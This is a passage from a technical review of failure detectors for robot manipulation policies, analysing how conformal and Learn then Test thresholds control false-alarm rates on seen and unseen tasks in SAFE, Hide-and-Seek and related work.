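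The results also don't fit the calibration rule. If the shared threshold lets through 17 unsafe movements out of 375, exchangeability implies that a new decision is both executed and unsafe with a probability of 18/376, or 4.8%. Since the robot acts on 80% of decisions, about 6% of executed movements should be unsafe, but the paper reports a median of 3.1%. For ketchup, it reports a median unsafe share of 6.1% under the shared threshold but also states that the task met the 5% limit in 71% of splits, which would put the median at or below 5% if both figures described the same splits. The direction of the result fits the theory, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

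### False alarms on unseen tasks in SAFE

The appendix of *SAFE* plots the true-negative rate (1 minus the false-alarm rate) on unseen tasks across the full range of target levels. SAFE's curves stay close to the target for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for the SimplerEnv robots. They fall below it for π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and for the real Franka arm, so there were more false alarms than the target allowed.

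The SimplerEnv result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers averaged all metrics over the two simulated robots. Each robot had one unseen task, so separate results would have given the false-alarm rate for each of those tasks under a pooled threshold.

The curves also come from a single random split of the tasks, and sampling error is considerable. π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 has about 84 calibration successes, and if 70% of them set the width of the band, the true false-alarm rate at a 10% target varies by almost four percentage points between calibration sets. Testing on about 90 successes from the unseen tasks adds about three points of variation. Even if the unseen tasks were exchangeable with the seen ones, an observed rate of 15% would not be surprising. Being below the target at many levels adds little evidence, because every point on a curve comes from the same rollouts.

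Other ways of computing scores have the same difficulty as SAFE's. The researchers applied the same kind of band to their comparison methods, including distances between features and disagreement between sampled actions, and none matched the target on every benchmark.

Results from different random splits also show how much tasks can differ. On SimplerEnv, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis-distance score has a standard deviation across splits of 3 points on seen tasks and 32 points on unseen ones. For SAFE-MLP, the standard deviations are 4 and 8 points. AUROC is again only indirect evidence, but a score whose AUROC varies this much between tasks is unlikely to have the same range of normal values in all of them.

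*SAFE* emphasizes that its detector catches more failures than the comparison methods, and argues that a missed failure can be much worse than a false alarm. That may justify accepting more false alarms. But two detectors with the same target level can have very different false-alarm rates on unseen tasks, so the one that catches more failures may simply have a threshold that is too low for those tasks.

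### Training scores to share a scale

A pooled threshold can work better if the detector's training gives all tasks similar scores. The training method in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* should have this effect, although its main purpose is to find when a rollout goes wrong.

The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each moment. Instead of labeling every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, as SAFE does, the researchers compare peaks. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout in a training batch, the loss is

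max(0, m − peak of failed rollout + peak of successful rollout),

where m is a margin. The loss is zero when the failed rollout's peak is higher by at least m. The formula doesn't require the two rollouts to come from the same task, so a successful cloth rollout can be paired with a failed button rollout. For π0, the researchers set m to 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the loss then reaches zero only if every successful peak is 0 and every failed peak is 1, whatever the task. A single threshold would suit all training tasks perfectly.

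A second loss finds the sharpest rise in the score within a failed rollout and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. It doesn't directly affect successful rollouts.

Training can bring the peaks of seen tasks onto a common scale, but nothing in the loss guarantees that successes at an unseen task will also have low peaks. The main results don't list false-alarm rates, but we can work out limits on them. They give balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so

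false-alarm rate ≤ 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy).

The results are averages over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. On a real robot arm with unseen kitchen tasks, balanced accuracy was 97.2%, so the average false-alarm rate was at most 5.6%. On unseen tasks with cubes, balanced accuracy was 91.4%, so the average false-alarm rate was at most 17.2%. Both rates are below the average target of 20%.

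For π0 on LIBERO-10, a second metric, weighted accuracy, makes it possible to estimate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Weighted accuracy is the share of all rollouts that the detector classifies correctly, so successes count for more when the robot usually succeeds. If each group of tasks has the overall success rate of 84.2%, the two accuracies determine both rates.

| Detector, with π0 on LIBERO-10 | Estimated false alarms, seen tasks | Estimated false alarms, unseen tasks | Estimated detection, unseen tasks |
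|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 6% | 7% | 85% |
| SAFE-MLP | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 51% | 73% |

These estimates are rough because success rates differ between splits. For SAFE-LSTM, the estimate for unseen tasks would be 55% if the robot succeeded in 75% of those rollouts, and 49% if it succeeded in 92%, so the large increase doesn't depend on the exact success rate.

All three detectors monitor the same policy on the same benchmark, and all use a band calibrated on successful rollouts. False alarms hardly change between seen and unseen tasks for Hide-and-Seek, but rise more than fourfold for SAFE-LSTM. Whether a pooled threshold still works on new tasks therefore seems to depend heavily on how the score was trained.

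The low false-alarm rate for Hide-and-Seek doesn't prove that successful runs have the same scores in every task. All three detectors have far fewer false alarms on seen tasks than a 20% target should produce, so their thresholds seem to be stricter than intended for a reason unrelated to new tasks. The rates are also averages over several tasks, so the rate on a single unseen task could be much higher.

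### Why a valid threshold misses its target in many runs

Podolinsky and colleagues give the most detailed false-alarm results. They trained their detector on LIBERO-X 14 times, with different training data or different held-out tasks, and calibrated it at seven target levels from 10% to 50%. Each run had 66 to 90 calibration successes and a similar number of test successes, all from the same 159 to 209 seen tasks. This left less than one calibration success per task on average, so separate thresholds for each task were impossible.

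With a constant conformal threshold, the average false-alarm rate on seen tasks was close to the target at every level, for example 9.3% at a 10% target and 19.2% at a 20% target. However, only 57–71% of individual runs met the target. The researchers present this as a weakness of conformal thresholds compared with their own method, but a correct conformal threshold should meet the target in about that share of runs.

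Suppose we calibrate on 70 successes and test on 70 more from the same pool, with a 10% target. The threshold is the seventh-largest calibration peak, and the run meets the target if at most seven test peaks are above it. This happens exactly when at least seven of the 14 highest peaks in the two sets combined come from the calibration set. Each of these 14 peaks is equally likely to come from either set, so the run has about a 61% chance of meeting the target. With slightly different sample sizes, the chance can be as low as 50%.

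The variation between runs is also about as large as the theory predicts. With 66 to 90 successes in each set, the observed false-alarm rate at a 10% target should have a standard deviation of about 4.5 to 5 percentage points, and the measured value is 4.4 points.

### Calibrating for a single run

An operator who deploys one detector may care more about that detector than about an average over many. Learn then Test, the procedure that Podolinsky and colleagues use to set targets for both false alarms and early detection, is designed for this purpose. At 90% confidence, it works like this:

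1. List 181 candidate thresholds from low to high.
2. For each candidate, count the false alarms among the calibration successes. Compute how likely it is that a threshold with a true false-alarm rate exactly at the target would produce so few.
3. Do the same for failures. Compute how likely it is that a threshold with an early detection rate exactly at its target would catch so many failures in time. Keep the larger of the two probabilities as the candidate's p-value.
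4. Begin at 40 different points in the list and move upward from each, accepting candidates for as long as the p-value is at most 0.0025. Stop at the first candidate that fails.
5. Choose the accepted threshold that catches the most failures early. If there is none, return no threshold.

The value 0.0025 is the 10% risk of error divided by the 40 starting points. No further correction is needed within each walk, because the walk stops at the first failure.

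Learn then Test is much stricter than a conformal threshold. With 80 calibration successes and a 20% target, a conformal threshold allows up to 15 false alarms in the calibration set, while Learn then Test allows up to six. At a 10% target, the limits are seven and one. The table compares the average false-alarm rates of the two methods. The rates for Learn then Test cover only the runs in which it returned a threshold.

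| Target | Conformal, seen tasks | Conformal, unseen tasks | Runs with a Learn then Test threshold | Learn then Test, seen tasks | Learn then Test, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% |

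Whenever Learn then Test returned a threshold, the false-alarm rate on seen tasks was within the target. But it found no usable threshold in any run at the 10% target, or in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs at the other targets. Podolinsky and colleagues regard returning no threshold as an advantage, because the operator learns before deployment that the detector can't meet both requirements.

### What happened on unseen tasks

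On unseen tasks, a conformal threshold produced up to almost twice as many false alarms as its target allowed. It met a 10% target in half of the runs and each target from 15% to 50% in at most 21%. A moving band like SAFE's did no better overall, meeting the 10% target in 36% of runs and the higher targets in at most 29%.

False-alarm rates also varied much more between runs on unseen tasks. At a 10% target, the standard deviation was 12.3 points, compared with 4.4 on seen tasks. Sampling error alone can't explain this increase, so some groups of unseen tasks must have had higher scores than others.

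Learn then Test met its false-alarm targets on unseen tasks in 40–86% of the runs where it returned a threshold. It has no guarantee there, because its proof also requires new rollouts to be exchangeable with the calibration data. Its better results seem to come from the extra margin in its threshold. An operator can get a similar margin by giving the conformal method a lower target:

| Method | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught early, unseen tasks |
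|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 10% target | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn then Test, 20% target | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The two rows are nearly the same, although the conformal results cover all 14 runs and the Learn then Test results only seven. Learn then Test chooses its margin by a rule that gives a guarantee on seen tasks, but the rule doesn't account for how far a new task's scores may differ. The margin was too small at the 40% and 50% targets, where the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks averaged 43.3% and 59.2%.

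The 14 runs use only ten different sets of unseen tasks, because the three runs that hold out individual tasks share one set and the three that hold out combinations of skills and objects share another. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as trends rather than precise rates.

The lower limit on the chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the robot fails. On LIBERO-X, where about 58% of rollouts fail, the limit is about 71% with a 20% false-alarm target and a 35% early-detection target. It held in every certified run, on both seen and unseen tasks. If only 20% of rollouts failed, the same targets would guarantee only that 30% of alarms are real.

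Few real-robot experiments have enough data for this procedure. With 40 starting points, a 10% false-alarm target requires at least 57 calibration successes, even if none triggers a false alarm, and a 20% target requires at least 27. In their tests on a real arm with eight tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, so they used the constant conformal threshold instead.
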